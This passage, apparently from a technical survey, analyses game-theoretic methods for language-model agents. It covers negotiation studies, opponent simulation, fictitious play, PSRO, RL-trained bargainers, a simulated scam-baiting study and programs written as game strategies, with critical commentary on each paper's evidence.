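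A small arithmetic error can make a negotiator accept a bad offer. When Ana offers Ben one lamp, the offer is worth 30 to him, less than his outside option of 40. If he mistakenly counts two lamps, he values the offer at 60 and accepts it. A firm opponent profits from such errors without knowing anything about Ben, because he will eventually make one if he receives enough low offers.

A few lines of code could prevent arithmetic errors by adding up the value of each offer and blocking any acceptance below the outside option. An agent with this check might do much better against the tough strategy without becoming any better at bargaining. The Michigan agents relied only on their prompts to avoid such errors, and Smithline and colleagues report that incremental strategic guidance reduced blatant mistakes.

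A ranking by equilibrium regret can miss weaknesses that only some opponents exploit. People choose an assistant for many reasons besides its skill at haggling, so an agent with a costly flaw can have millions of users. This weakens the usual argument for the measure, which is that rational opponents will avoid obviously flawed agents, so performance against such agents should count for little. Li and Wellman allow for this by saying that an analyst who has grounds to expect opponents with particular flaws should measure regret against a solution that includes them. If most buyers in a market used an agent that gave in to repeated demands, a seller would have good reason to be tough, even if that strategy had a high regret against the equilibrium.

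### Individual success and joint welfare

In the study, agents that earned more for themselves also tended to produce higher welfare and fairer divisions. The players value the items differently, so a good division can help both. Ana and Ben together get 144 from their deal, but would have got only 72 from their outside options if they had failed to agree after the same delay. An agent that proposes sensible trades and doesn't miscalculate will often raise its opponent's payoff along with its own.

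Success and welfare stop going together when one side gives in to bad offers. If Ben accepts Ana's repeated demand, she earns 9.9 more than in the compromise and he earns 56.7 less. Success and welfare can therefore go together when the opponents come from an equilibrium of competent agents, even if the same agents would take advantage of weaker ones. The finding is a correlation across about a dozen agents, several of which share a model, so it doesn't establish that making any one of them a stronger bargainer would benefit the other side.

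Larger experiments have since found both effects at once. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models in three negotiation settings. More capable agents produced more joint value but also extracted more from weaker opponents. The extra value didn't always reach the weaker side, so choosing a more capable agent could leave that side worse off. Unequal ability was less of a problem in treaty negotiations than in dividing items.

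*When LLM Agents Negotiate* finds that a model's capability mainly affects how much value the pair creates, while the company that made the model strongly influences who receives that value. A model from one company can take a larger share than a more capable model from another. This fits the Michigan result that the tough strategy exposed weaknesses in two companies' models.

### What the prompts changed

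The clearest benefit of the added guidance was that it prevented blunders. The advice may have compensated for skills that some models lacked. For example, a sentence about checking the outside option is most useful to a model that would otherwise fail to check it. The same prompt can therefore be a good strategy for only some models, and each row of the table represents a prompt paired with a model.

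It's harder to tell whether a prompt can get a model to use what it learns about an opponent, which is the aim of the longest Michigan prompt. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* found that language models could mostly state what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use that knowledge in later offers. Opening demands and small accommodations from turn to turn influenced the outcome more. In Ana's position, such a model might correctly say that Ben prefers lamps and then give him the desk. Advice on inferring Ben's values would cover something the model could already do.

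According to that study, good final payoffs also aren't sufficient evidence of strategic skill. An agent can earn a high score by avoiding bad deals, facing opponents who accept bad deals, or planning several offers ahead, and the average payoffs in the Michigan table combine the effects of all three. o3-mini's extra reasoning before each offer is one plausible explanation for its lead, since it would help with arithmetic and planning. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, however, giving models more computation for reasoning didn't reliably improve their bargaining. Testing the same model at several reasoning budgets, with a calculator to rule out arithmetic errors, could show how much of the lead comes from strategy.

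The study's ranking of companies is out of date because newer negotiating agents have appeared since the five models it tested. The weaknesses that the tough strategy exposed are especially likely to change. If a model never accepted less than its outside option, a rigid bargainer would often get only its own outside option.

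## Simulating the opponent during a negotiation

A negotiator can simulate its opponent during the talks. Before each message, it forecasts how this particular opponent would react to several possible messages, then sends the one with the best forecast. This requires a good model of the opponent but no payoff table. By contrast, the Michigan agents kept the same prompt from the first offer to the last, and the DeepMind solver chose its instructions before the talks began.

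### Fictitious play

One way to build such a model is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 and Shen and colleagues adapted to written policies. In the original version, a player counts how often the opponent has used each strategy and best-responds to those frequencies.

Suppose two negotiators use this method in the firm-or-soft game, where firm earns 6 against soft and 0 against firm, while soft earns 4 and 2. Both open firm, and both choose firm when the options tie:

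| Round | Estimated chance that the other is firm | Firm would earn | Soft would earn | Both choose | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No data yet | – | – | Firm | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Soft | 4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 | Firm | 0 |

After round 3, each player has seen the other choose firm in two of three rounds, so both switch back to soft, and they keep alternating from then on. Each is firm half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but because they always make the same choice, their average payoff is 2 instead of the equilibrium's 3.

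Smooth fictitious play adds a small random number to each estimated payoff before the negotiator picks the highest. When two options tie, each negotiator effectively chooses between them at random, independently of the other, so their choices soon stop being synchronized.

In a game with a fixed list of strategies, the smooth version comes with a guarantee. Write $s_t$ and $b_t$ for the player's and the opponent's choices in round $t$. The player's total regret after $T$ rounds is the gap between its payoff and that of the best single strategy in hindsight:

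$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_s \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(s, b_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(s_t, b_t)$$

If the noise shrinks at the right rate, expected regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, so average regret per round approaches zero whatever the opponent does. If this holds for every player, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

However, the comparison in hindsight keeps the opponent's moves fixed. Against an opponent who is always firm, the player settles on soft and earns 2 a round with almost no regret, while the opponent earns 6. The opponent might have given way if the player had held firm for a few rounds, but this measure of regret ignores that possibility.

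### Five candidates and a forecast for each

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, adapt smooth fictitious play to repeated negotiations in ordinary language. Counting no longer works, because opponents rarely write the same message twice, and no search can cover every possible reply. Language models therefore imitate the opponent and propose the candidate replies. At each of its turns, the agent does the following:

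1. It summarises the earlier negotiations, including their prices and payoffs, and considers what to change.
2. It describes five different strategies in words, such as tit-for-tat or a fair split, and writes one move for each. A move contains a formal part (a proposal, acceptance or rejection) and a free message.
3. It plays out the rest of the negotiation from each move. A second model, which has read the transcripts of past negotiations, plays the opponent.
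4. It sends the move with the highest simulated payoff, and starts again at its next turn.

Suppose a seller has previously settled at 55, 54 and 56, and the buyer can pay up to 63. The first candidate message leads to a simulated deal at 52, which would earn the buyer 11. The second leads to a deal at 55, which would earn 8, and the third makes the simulated seller walk away. The buyer sends the first. If the real seller still holds out for 55, the buyer uses the transcript of that refusal in its forecasts for the next negotiation.

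When the second model cannot confidently predict how the opponent would react, its prompt instructs it to assume the best outcome for the agent. Reinforcement learning uses similar optimism to encourage exploration. The agent tries an untested move, then uses the real reply to correct the forecast. However, this optimism will tend to make simulated payoffs too high, especially for the moves about which the agent has the least evidence.

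Liu and colleagues also prove that no fixed strategy is best against every opponent. Their proof uses an opponent who accepts a deal only after the opening message that the fixed strategy is least likely to send. This is a weak argument for simulation, because an agent that simulates opponents would have almost no chance of guessing that message either. Their experiment with seven prompts, including "cunning", "desperate" and "tit-for-tat", is more relevant to ordinary bargaining. None of the seven did best against all the others.

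### Results in two trading games

In the buyer-seller game, the seller's cost is 43 and the buyer's budget is 63, so a deal divides a surplus of 20. In the resource game, each player holds 25 units of a resource it values at 0.5 per unit and 5 units of another it values at 2.5 per unit. The other player's values are reversed, so if they swapped all 25 of their plentiful units, each would gain 50. A program computes the payoffs in both games without a judge.

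The main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could see the full history of past negotiations. The table gives the average gain over the same model without any added method in the buyer-seller game, though the paper doesn't state the scale:

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4, buyer / seller | Qwen3, buyer / seller | Llama 3.3, buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer thinking | +2.02 / −1.47 | −0.42 / +11.18 | – |
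| A model picks among five candidates | +0.68 / +2.06 | +4.06 / +18.10 | −1.82 / +10.64 |
| All simulations in one long response | +0.04 / +1.36 | +2.58 / +11.12 | +0.30 / +5.28 |
| Separate simulation, ordinary candidates | −1.16 / +2.78 | +1.60 / +11.62 | −1.78 / −1.28 |
| Separate simulation, candidates from listed strategies | +3.02 / +2.80 | +10.04 / +18.54 | +4.80 / +14.74 |

Simulation helped buyers little when the candidates came from repeated sampling of the same prompt. Listing distinct strategies first produced more varied candidates to compare by simulation. For sellers, asking a model to pick a candidate without simulation was sometimes almost as good as the full method. With Qwen3, for example, the gain was 18.10 without simulation and 18.54 with the full method, each with a reported uncertainty of about 2.

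Across both games, the full method had the highest average in eleven of twelve comparisons with these three models. The exception was Llama when it moved second in the resource game, where all three other methods tested did better. In a separate test with Gemini, using four candidates gained 12.13 and took about 11 times as many tokens as the plain model, while using ten gained 12.73 and took about 29 times as many.

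The forecasts also improved as transcripts accumulated, and the simulation more often chose the candidate that would have done best against the real opponent. But these opponents may have been easy to learn. The method models average past behaviour, so it works best against an opponent that hardly changes. When Liu and colleagues had two Gemini models negotiate 20 times, payoffs mostly stayed about the same from the first five negotiations to the last five.

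### What an inaccurate forecast can cost

Another theorem in the paper relates the quality of the opponent model to the agent's payoff. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, and at each of the opponent's turns $h$ the model's probability for any set of replies is off by at most $\epsilon_h$. The forecast payoff of a complete plan is then off by at most $E = \sum_h \epsilon_h$.

The theorem also puts a limit of $E$ on how much a plan that is optimal against the simulated opponent can lose against the real one. That limit should be $2E$, because the simulation can underestimate one plan's payoff and overestimate another's. For the same reason, a judge's payoff errors of up to $e$ allow a regret of $2e$.

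In a ten-turn negotiation the opponent moves five times, so an error of 0.1 on each of those moves makes $2E = 1$, the whole payoff range. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that picks the best of five moves instead of finding an optimal plan, as this one does.

The $\sqrt T$ guarantee doesn't help either. The proof's bound on average regret is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln |A| / T}$, where $|A|$ is the number of available strategies. Even if a strategy were just one of the $10^{235}$ possible 50-piece messages, the bound would allow the maximum regret until the agent had negotiated more than 500 times with the same opponent. The evidence for the method is therefore its measured payoffs.

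### Reasoning about the other player in levels

Shen and colleagues used fictitious play to produce policies that are fixed before the game starts, so the agent doesn't forecast an opponent's replies during the talks. The aim is to avoid long chains of "I think that you think". If two players each have five options, reasoning four levels deep produces $25^4$, or about 390,000, branches. Fictitious play replaces the chain with four rounds of one-level reasoning.

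In an internal tournament between each method's successive policies, both versions of fictitious play improved more over the rounds than a method that prompted the model to reason about the opponent's views. Self-reflection and debate stalled or got worse. The benefit was clearest in games with chance or hidden information. In Kuhn poker, the full method scored 0.583, while a single unrevised policy scored 0.493. In Nim, where a player can calculate the winning move from the position, the full method scored 0.485, below the unrevised policy's 0.601.

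Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, build up the levels explicitly. At level 0, they ask Llama 2 for a move many times and use the frequencies of its answers as a mixed strategy. At each later level, the model suggests responses to earlier strategies. Of their three algorithms, one responds only to the previous level, another to an even mixture of all previous levels (fictitious play), and the third to the Nash equilibrium of a growing list of strategies (a version of PSRO). The first two simulate games to choose among the suggestions, while the PSRO version adds the most common suggestion to its list.

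The games have no dialogue. In Colonel Blotto, two players divide troops among battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. Left to itself, Llama 2 favoured allocations that abandoned one or two battlefields. The table shows how exploitable the resulting strategies were, where 0 means that an opponent who knows the strategy gains no advantage:

| Game | Respond to previous level | Respond to all levels | Respond to equilibrium of list |
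|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Tennis Coach (ordering four players) | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| Auction in which every bidder pays | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.059 |

Responding only to the previous level produced cycles, repeating every three rounds in Colonel Blotto and every four in Tennis Coach. Fictitious play did better in both games but never converged in the auction, where the PSRO version was by far the hardest to exploit. That version still earned no more there than a model prompted to reason step by step, so a strategy that is hard to exploit need not earn the most against a particular opponent.

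Kempinski and colleagues prove that a simplified version of PSRO keeps the usual guarantee of eventually reaching a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee is more useful in their Colonel Blotto game than in conversations, because the game has only 45 possible troop allocations to list.

### Training the negotiator instead

Simulation has to be paid for at every turn. Training a model's weights costs a lot once, after which the model can negotiate without simulating anything. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products from another copy of the same model. A *verifiable reward* is one that a program can compute from the outcome. For a buyer with budget $B$ who pays price $P$ to a seller with cost $C$, it is

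$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

The buyer earns 0 if there is no deal and −1 if it offers more than its budget. On one test product with a budget of \$56, the untrained model opened at \$50 and soon paid the full \$56. The trained model opened at \$10, raised its offer to \$25 and then \$30, and bought at that price. If the seller's cost were \$26, the untrained model would earn 0 and the trained model 0.87.

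During training, the buyer first learned to open very low, which led to a period of deadlock. It then made more moderate offers, and later lowered its openings again while still closing about 90% of deals. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute this last stage to better persuasion.

On 128 unseen products, the trained buyer averaged a reward of 0.766, compared with 0.402 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning and 0.342 for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.408, still well above GPT-5.4's 0.182 as a buyer. But it closed only 75% of deals against that seller, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4. Against a seller told to be unyielding, the trained buyer averaged only 0.117, though the best untrained model averaged about zero.

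The seller's weights stayed fixed throughout training, so in PSRO terms the buyer is an oracle's response to one opponent. Nobody then trained a seller to respond to the buyer. The results with other sellers show that some of the buyer's skill transfers, but they don't show that it would do well once sellers learned to expect a \$10 opening.

In *self-play*, one model learns both sides, so it doesn't need a fixed opponent, but training can get stuck. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns more than a running average of past rewards, called the baseline. If every game ends in a draw worth 0, the baseline is also 0 and the model has nothing to learn from. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in language games, where outcomes became predictable and the model's win rate against a fixed Gemini opponent fell even as its training reward rose.

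The remedy keeps a fast and a slow running average of rewards. If the two agree and nearly all games end the same way, the method treats training as stuck. It then subtracts the highest fast average so far from the reward for the common outcome, and the lowest from the rewards for rare outcomes. If those averages are 0.4 and −0.4, then at full strength a routine draw counts as $0 - 0.4 = -0.4$ and a rare win as $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$, which encourages the model to try something else.

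With a 4-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues' method raised the average win rate in a negotiation game to 32.4%, compared with 20.7% for the best earlier method. On a harder version with random values, the win rates were closer, at 15.4% and 14.5%. The method trains a single policy and doesn't maintain a population of opponents, although Wang and colleagues call it evolutionary.

The method can also misclassify a model as stuck when it has found an equilibrium. Perfect play in noughts and crosses always ends in a draw, so the running averages would agree and the outcomes would be uniform. The correction would then push the model away from the equilibrium.

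### Best responses and equilibria

A best response can be very different from an equilibrium strategy. If an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, always playing rock is a best response, since every choice earns the same on average. But an opponent who notices can win every round by playing paper. An agent that plays a best response to an accurate simulation of its opponent may therefore be easy to exploit.

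Of these methods, only the PSRO version in *Game of Thoughts* solves for an equilibrium at each step, and it does so over a list of strategies in small games without dialogue. There is some evidence that the policies from Shen and colleagues are stable, because they lost less than the alternatives when an attacker adapted to them. However, nobody has shown that the written version of fictitious play converges. The two training methods raised average reward or win rate against particular opponents.

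Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that their method can lead to more efficient equilibria, because total payoffs in the resource game were highest when both sides used it. But play can have high total payoffs without being in equilibrium, as happens when both negotiators are soft in the firm-or-soft game.

To test for an equilibrium, researchers would have to hold one agent fixed and search for an opponent that does better against it. They could do this with little change to the setup used to train the Qwen3 buyer, by freezing the trained buyer and training the seller. If the seller soon learned to refuse low openings and the buyer's reward fell far below 0.766, much of the buyer's success would have come from facing a seller that couldn't adapt.

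## Scam calls: an equilibrium over conversational tactics

Unlike two bargainers, who can both gain from a deal, a telephone scammer and the person who answers usually want opposite things. *Scam-baiting* means posing as a victim to waste a scammer's time. In *Game of Phones*, Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) simulated scam-baiting calls with language models on both ends and computed a Nash equilibrium over the two sides' tactics. They report that models that could see the scores from earlier calls used a mix of tactics closer to the equilibrium than simple baselines did.

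### How a simulated call works

The scammer wants the name, number, expiry date and security code on a payment card. The baiter tries to prolong the call and may give out fake details to do so. Each side has ten tactics. The scammer's include urgency, authority, reassurance and hanging up, and the baiter's include delay, counter-questioning, fabricated information and pretended naivety. A tactic applies to one message, like the tones in DeepMind's fruit game, so it isn't a complete strategy.

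The same language model plays every part in a call. Each turn has four steps:

1. A selector reads the conversation, along with the tactics and payoffs from this call and the 20 before it, and picks the scammer's tactic.
2. A message generator writes a message that uses the tactic.
3. A second selector and generator do the same for the baiter.
4. An analyser lists the personal details disclosed so far, and a formula converts them into a payoff.

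The call ends when the scammer has all four card details, when the scammer hangs up, or after 50 turns. The model's weights never change, so it can learn only from the history in its prompt.

### How the formula scores a turn

Let $f$ be the share of card details that the scammer has, $r$ the number of other personal details and $t$ the turn number. With the paper's settings, the scammer's payoff for a turn is

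$$U_S(t) = \frac{1}{1-f} + 5\,(1-e^{-0.15r}) - \frac{t}{10} + W$$

The bonus $W$ is 15 if the scammer hangs up early, 100 if it completes the card, and 0 otherwise. The first term is 100 when the card is complete. The baiter's payoff is the negative of the scammer's, so the game is zero-sum.

If the baiter has disclosed nothing, the scammer's payoff is 0 on turn 10 and −3 on turn 40. If the scammer has three of the four card details, both payoffs are 3 higher.

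The team chose these values by hand because it had no data on real scammers' decisions. The formula counts an invented card number as a gain for the scammer, although a real scammer couldn't buy anything with it. The published scores may also have been calculated with a different formula. In the one call the paper excerpts, the scammer's running total rises by 24 on the turn that completes the card, whereas this formula would add nearly 200.

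### Solving a zero-sum game

Basta and colleagues build one payoff table per model, with a row for each scammer tactic and a column for each baiter tactic. Each cell contains the scammer's average payoff over all turns in which that pair occurred. They solve the table with a *linear program*, a method for maximising or minimising a quantity subject to linear constraints.

The scammer's program finds the mixture of tactics that maximizes $v$, the lowest average payoff the scammer gets against any baiter tactic. The baiter's program finds the mixture that minimizes the highest average payoff the scammer can get.

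Here is an invented game with two tactics on each side, showing the scammer's payoffs:

| | Baiter delays | Baiter questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scammer pressures | 4 | 1 |
| Scammer reassures | 2 | 3 |

If the scammer pressures with probability $x$, its average payoff is $4x + 2(1-x) = 2 + 2x$ against delay and $x + 3(1-x) = 3 - 2x$ against questions. The scammer can guarantee only the smaller of the two, which is largest when they are equal, at $x = 1/4$, where both are 2.5.

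If the baiter delays with probability $y$, the scammer averages $1 + 3y$ by pressuring and $3 - y$ by reassuring. The baiter minimizes the larger of these averages by setting $y = 1/2$, which makes both 2.5. This ceiling on the scammer's average equals the average the scammer can guarantee, as John von Neumann proved in 1928 for every finite two-player zero-sum game. Etessami (2026), in *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*, calls this number the minimax value, and *Game of Phones* calls it the game value.

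### The three models

The team ran 100 calls each with GPT-4, Mixtral 8x22B and DeepSeek-Chat, all of which newer models have since surpassed. It compared the baiter's actual mix of tactics with the equilibrium mix using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the mixes are identical, and cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are identical.

| | GPT-4 | Mixtral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
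| Average turns per call | 35 | 29 | 42 |
| Calls won by the scammer | 49% | 88% | 41% |
| Calls in which it completed the card | 11% | 24% | 13% |
| Game value | 0.067 | 0.978 | 0 |
| Divergence from equilibrium | 0.206 | 0.158 | 0.102 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.566 | 0.845 | 0.973 |

DeepSeek's baiter used counter-questioning in 70% of its turns, close to the 72% in its equilibrium. GPT-4's baiter delayed in 34% of its turns, compared with 12% in its equilibrium, and fabricated information in 14%, compared with 54%. Delaying makes up 12% to 29% of each of the three equilibria, so Basta and colleagues call it universally effective.

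The table doesn't support the paper's further conclusion that baiters closer to equilibrium do better. Mixtral is closer to its equilibrium than GPT-4 on both measures, yet its scammer won 88% of calls, compared with 49% for GPT-4's. Because each model played only against itself, DeepSeek's results may reflect a weak scammer as much as a strong baiter. Pairing every scammer with every baiter would separate these effects.

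The win rates are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define a win. The scammers won 178 calls but completed the card in only about 48. Hang-ups are too rare to account for the rest, making up less than 0.1% of each model's turns. Mixtral had fewer than three in 2,900 turns. If only those calls and the 24 with a completed card had ended early, at least 74 calls would have lasted 50 turns each. That would be 3,700 turns, more than the team recorded for Mixtral.

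### Cells with no data

A table of ten scammer tactics by ten baiter tactics has 100 cells, and many must have been empty. DeepSeek's scammer never used emotional manipulation, so that row had no data. Its baiter tried to extract information from the scammer in about 0.1% of turns, or roughly four times in 4,200, so at most about four of that column's ten cells had data. The paper doesn't report what values it used for the empty cells.

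Those numbers can determine the equilibrium. Under the formula, a scammer that hangs up before turn 50 earns more than $15 + 1 - 5 = 11$, whatever the baiter does. If every payoff in the hang-up row had been this high, the scammer could have guaranteed itself at least 11 by always hanging up. The reported game values are all below 1, so the row must have contained other numbers, unless the team left it out or used a different formula.

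The equilibria also contain suspicious ties. DeepSeek's equilibrium scammer uses one tactic almost all the time, while its baiter mixes four. As in the firm-or-soft game, the tactics in an equilibrium mixture must earn the same on average against the opponent, so the baiter's four must score almost equally against the scammer's main tactic. Averages of real turns would hardly ever tie like this, but empty cells filled with the same number would. DeepSeek's game value of exactly 0, which Basta and colleagues interpret as parity between the two sides, could come from cells filled with zeros.

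### A tactic's payoff depends on when a player uses it

In *Game of Phones*, the selector names a tactic and the generator then writes a message to fit it. This avoids one source of error, because nobody has to infer the tactic behind a message from the finished transcript. But the selector reads the conversation before it chooses, so its choice can depend on how the call is going. The payoff also depends on the state of the call, because it includes the turn number and everything disclosed so far.

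Suppose that the baiter's tactics have no effect, every call lasts 50 turns, and the baiter never discloses anything. The baiter asks questions for the first 25 turns and delays for the last 25. The scammer's average payoff is $1 - 13/10 = -0.3$ in the first half and $1 - 38/10 = -2.8$ in the second. Delaying therefore looks better for the baiter than asking questions by 2.5. This false advantage is larger than any of the reported game values.

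Disclosures can distort the table in the other direction. If the baiter pretends to be naive only after giving away three card details, naivety scores worse than it would have at the start. The table also doesn't account for delayed effects. If a clumsy question makes the scammer hang up two turns later, the penalty goes to whatever tactic the baiter is using when the scammer leaves.

The paper suggests that reassurance undermines otherwise effective baiting, because scammers used it so often in the calls they won. That frequency is misleading on its own, because they used reassurance about as often across all calls. With DeepSeek, it made up 61% of the scammer's tactics in the calls the scammer won and 64% across all calls. With Mixtral, the figures were 58% and 60%. Only GPT-4's scammer used it more in the calls it won, at 26% compared with 22% overall.

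### Two ways to randomise

In a *micro-randomised trial*, researchers repeatedly assign each participant one of several treatments at random, with known probabilities. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) describes the design for health apps. In a scam-baiting version, a program would choose the baiter's tactic at random on every turn, regardless of the conversation so far. Delay would then be equally likely early or late in the call, and before or after a disclosure. Researchers could compare what happened after each tactic, such as how many more turns the scammer stayed on the line.

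The result would still depend on what the baiter does on the other turns. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains that an effect measured this way depends on the trial's randomisation policy. A delay that works well among nine other tactics might drive the scammer away if the baiter used it every time. The trial's estimate of the effect of one more delay could therefore be a poor predictor of the payoff from always delaying.

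*Game of Phones* may have come close to this design. The paper describes a selector that gives each tactic a probability, and the system then draws one tactic according to those probabilities. If the probabilities were recorded, an analyst could correct for uneven choices by giving more weight to turns on which the system drew an unlikely tactic. However, the paper's list of recorded data doesn't include them, and the printed prompt asks the model for a single tactic. The team did release its turn-level labels and scores, so an analyst can compare tactics used at the same stage of a call with the same details disclosed. That would remove much of the timing effect, but not the effect of other differences, such as how impatient the scammer had become.

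The other way is the usual EGTA procedure, which assigns each side a complete strategy before the call starts. *Learning Parameterized Families of Games* (2023) warns that purely observational payoff data generally isn't enough for its method, which must be able to sample any combination on demand.

A baiter's strategy might then be "delay until the scammer threatens to leave, then invent one detail". With five strategies per side and 40 calls for each pair, the team would need 1,000 calls. Each cell of the payoff table would contain the average payoff of a whole call, including any delayed effects, and no cell would be empty. An equilibrium of that table would show which strategies the two sides could use without either gaining by switching to another on the list.

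### Does matching the equilibrium show learning?

Basta and colleagues compare each model's mix of tactics with two baselines, one that picks tactics at random and one that always uses the model's most frequent tactic. The models' mixes were closer to equilibrium than either baseline, and their divergence from it was 29–80% lower than that of random choice. But neither baseline shows what a model would do without seeing its past payoffs, so the comparison can't establish whether the models learned from those payoffs or already favored these tactics.

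Changes over time are better evidence of learning, and these were small. Divergence fell by 13% over GPT-4's four batches of 25 calls. DeepSeek's fell by 14% by the third batch and did not fall further in the fourth, and Mixtral's fell by 10% and then levelled off. Most of DeepSeek's 80% advantage over random choice must therefore have been present in the first batch. The model could have learned something within those 25 calls, or it may tend to ask questions whatever the payoffs are. Running the same model with the payoffs hidden or shuffled would distinguish these explanations.

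A baiter can also match the equilibrium proportions and still play badly. In the invented game, the equilibrium baiter delays half the time. A baiter who strictly alternates between delaying and questioning does too, but a scammer who notices the pattern can pressure on one turn and reassure on the next, raising the scammer's average payoff from 2.5 to 3.5.

Longer calls would be more direct evidence that the method works. Basta and colleagues compare their results with those of an earlier system that used fixed prompts and no payoffs. *Bot Wars Evolved* (Basta, Atkins and Kaafar, 2025) tested that system on 3,200 simulated calls. With DeepSeek, the average call rose from 23 turns in the earlier system to 42 in the new one. It rose from 21 to 29 with Mixtral but stayed at 35 with GPT-4. Feedback from payoffs may not explain the gains, because the two studies used different prompts and scams,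 and the second used a larger Mixtral model.

The reported fall in card theft is less convincing. For DeepSeek, the new paper reports that scammers obtained the full card in 49% of the earlier calls and 13% of its own. But the 49% matches the average of a column in the earlier paper that counts calls in which the victim revealed financial information, apparently of any kind. Getting one card detail is much easier than getting all four, so the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement.

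### Simulated and real callers

Basta and colleagues support their payoff formula by showing that scammers mostly hung up when the formula gave them a negative payoff. But these scammers were language models that had read payoffs from the same formula, so the result shows that they responded to the scores, not that criminals weigh time and card details as the formula does.

The tactics are more closely connected to real calls. They are based partly on *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023), which studied recordings that scam-baiters had posted on YouTube. The paper cautions that these aren't true scam calls, because the person answering knows about the scam. This matters less for designing a baiter, since the scammers were real and mostly didn't know they were talking to a baiter.

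Real scammers often don't reply. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, analysed a system that used a language model to email 2,638 known scam addresses, with a person reviewing each message. Of these addresses, 48.7% replied, and about half of the silent ones were no longer active. The simulated scammers always answer, so the simulation doesn't test whether a baiter is good at starting a conversation.

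A baiter may not need an equilibrium strategy to waste a caller's time. Sahin, Relieu and Francillon (2017) studied "Lenny", a bot that plays recorded messages and has no model of its opponent. Lenny kept callers talking for tens of minutes, and the callers clearly recognised it as a bot in only 5% of the recorded calls. Dali Kaafar, a co-author of *Game of Phones*, develops a scam-baiting voice bot called Apate, according to Thomson Reuters. Randomly routing suspected scam calls to Lenny, to a language model with a fixed prompt, or to one that sees its past payoffs would show whether the more complex bots keep real scammers on the line longer.

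## Strategies written as programs instead of prompts

Filling a payoff table with conversations is slow, because a language model has to write every message of every simulated game. It is much faster to have the model write each strategy once, as a computer program that then plays by itself. A group at Meta tried this with checkers in 2025, and a DeepMind group tried it in 2026 with repeated rock-paper-scissors and a small poker game. Both used PSRO with a language model as the oracle. These games contain no dialogue, but their rules determine every payoff exactly, so the results show how well such an oracle works when a judge's scoring errors can't mislead it.

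### Checkers programs that respond to other programs

Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies*, called their system LLM-PSRO. Each run began with three *bots*, or game-playing programs, written by a language model that knew nothing about the opponents. A round then had four steps:

1. Every pair of bots plays 1,000 games. A win counts 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1.
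2. Fictitious play on the resulting table finds an approximate Nash equilibrium.
3. The system builds a "mixture bot", which picks one of the listed bots at random before each game, using the equilibrium probabilities.
4. CodeLlama, a model with 7 billion parameters, reads the mixture bot's full code and writes several programs to beat it. Each candidate plays the mixture bot 1,000 times, and the best one joins the list.

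The last step resembles the shotgun oracle that Gemp and colleagues used for prompts, but testing takes far less compute because the games require no calls to a language model. Eight bots make 28 pairings, so at 1,000 games per pairing, a full table takes 28,000 games.

After five rounds, the three original bots had about a quarter of the equilibrium probability, averaged over 20 runs, although they were three of the eight bots on the list. Bachrach and colleagues conclude that the newer bots were stronger. The evidence is thin, because equilibrium shares can vary widely between runs. The average would also be a quarter if the original bots had kept the whole equilibrium in five runs and lost all of it in the other fifteen. The runs also included no outside checkers program, so the newer bots could have been better than the original three and still weak.

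### Three ways to refine a program

The DeepMind system, Code-Space Response Oracles (CSRO), uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to add one program in each of 20 rounds. The prompt contains the rules of the game, the required program format, and information about the opponents in the current equilibrium, given either as source code or as a plain-language description that a language model writes from the code. To keep the prompt short, some versions include only the five opponents with the largest equilibrium weights, or only those above a minimum weight.

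Hennes and colleagues compared three versions of the oracle:

- *No refinement*: the model's first program joins the list.
- *Linear refinement*: the new program plays against the equilibrium mixture. If it loses on average, the model sees the result and tries again, up to ten times. A new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher, and the process stops once the program no longer loses.
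- *Evolutionary search*: AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system, keeps many programs in separate groups to preserve variety. A language model repeatedly edits the better ones, and their average payoff against the mixture determines which survive.

A payoff of zero against the equilibrium is a sensible stopping point for linear refinement, because no listed strategy earns more than that in a symmetric zero-sum game. A program with a positive payoff therefore does better against the equilibrium than all of them. But the rule also accepts a payoff of exactly zero. In rock-paper-scissors, it would accept a program that moves at random, which averages zero against every opponent and exploits no weakness.

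### Rock-paper-scissors against 43 bots

A match has 1,000 throws, each worth 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The opponents are 43 hand-written bots from two programming competitions held around 2000. One always plays rock, and another plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's last move. The two winners, Iocaine Powder and Greenberg, predict the opponent's next move in many ways and follow whichever method has worked best so far.

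Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned these bots into a test with three scores. Let $u(\pi, b)$ be the average payoff per match of agent $\pi$ against bot $b$:

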